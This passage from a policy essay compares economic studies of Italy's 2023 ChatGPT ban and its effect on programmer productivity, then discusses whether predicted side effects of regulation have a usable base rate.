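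Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT. That figure describes one narrow measure, the chance that a user published a new software release on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or another organisation, that chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4 percent, and the effect disappeared after two days. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and users who listed no organisation showed none either.

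A year later the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used more data and reached a different result. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues then studied a longer period in *Beyond Code* (2025).

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
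| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period studied after the block began | Five working days | Four working days | The four-week block and the four weeks after it |
| Overall result | Half as many releases for two days, among users with an organisation | No significant change, except that users resolved fewer reported problems | 6.4 percent less coding activity |
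| Less experienced users | No clear difference | More output, and project owners accepted more of it | Largest loss of productivity |

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest in their second paper that beginners had been losing time on wrong answers from ChatGPT that they could not recognise as wrong, although they might also have found the tool distracting. They end both papers by advising policymakers to consider the economic cost before banning a technology. The advice is sensible, but the main evidence for it changed from a large loss in the first paper to almost no average loss in the second.

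Bonabi and colleagues object that four days are too few, because programmers work in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. Their longer period is better suited to testing the warning about competitiveness, since nobody expected four days of data to settle that question. But their measure of productivity adds up new projects, submitted code and proposed changes, so ten trivial edits count for more than one important one. The 2024 paper also measured whether project owners accepted the proposed changes, which is closer to quality.

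Even if the 6.4 percent figure is right, a programmer lost a little over one working day of activity during the four-week block. That is a real side effect, but far from a severe threat to the country's competitiveness. It stayed small largely because the authority could lift the block quickly. The studies cannot show what a block of several years would have done. Programmers might have fallen further behind, or they might have switched to other tools, such as GitHub's own coding assistant, which remained available during the four-week block.

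The block was also partly ineffective because some programmers evaded it. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for virtual private networks jumped on the first working day and then declined over the next three. The measured loss is therefore probably smaller than the loss from a block that nobody could evade.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used share prices instead. They argue that the block surprised investors, because the regulator had given no warning and was enforcing privacy law rather than reacting to ChatGPT's economic effects. According to WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), they concluded that the block had harmed companies' productivity and changed how investors behaved. Share prices are a poor measure of what companies lost, because they reflect investors' expectations at a time when nobody knew how long the block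 would last.

### Is there a base rate?

None of these studies shows what share of predicted side effects turn out to be real, which a legislator could use as the starting probability for a new prediction. They cover a few rules that happened to leave good data, and their definitions of success differ. In the Italian case, critics were probably right if they predicted some loss but wrong if they predicted a severe one. Peltzman's forecast about car safety fared similarly.

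Selection also distorts the record, because researchers can test only the forecasts that failed to stop a measure. This can make critics look less accurate than they are, or more. Suppose critics forecast side effects for 100 measures and are right about 40. If legislators judge the forecasts well, they might drop 30 measures, 20 of which would have had the side effect. Of the 70 forecasts that researchers can then test, 20 are correct, or 29 percent. If legislators instead give in to the best-funded lobby, they might drop 30 measures of which only 5 would have had the side effect. Then 35 of the 70 testable forecasts are correct, or 50 percent. Nobody knows which case is closer to what happens with AI measures.

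The record suggests that a forecast of some side effect is fairly likely to be right, because people usually respond to a rule in ways its drafters did not intend. A forecast that the side effect will cancel the rule's benefit is less likely to be right, though the app study shows that large effects do occur.

A rough estimate of the probability of a serious side effect is sometimes enough to decide whether to delay a measure. Suppose a legislator can say only that the probability is between 10 and 40 percent. In the earlier examples, waiting was the better choice above a break-even probability of 8, 33 or 50 percent, depending on the repair time and on what the delay would reveal. If the break-even point is 8 percent, the legislator should wait, and if it is 50 percent, the legislator should act. If it is 33 percent, the general record is not enough to decide, and the legislator needs evidence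 about the particular measure.
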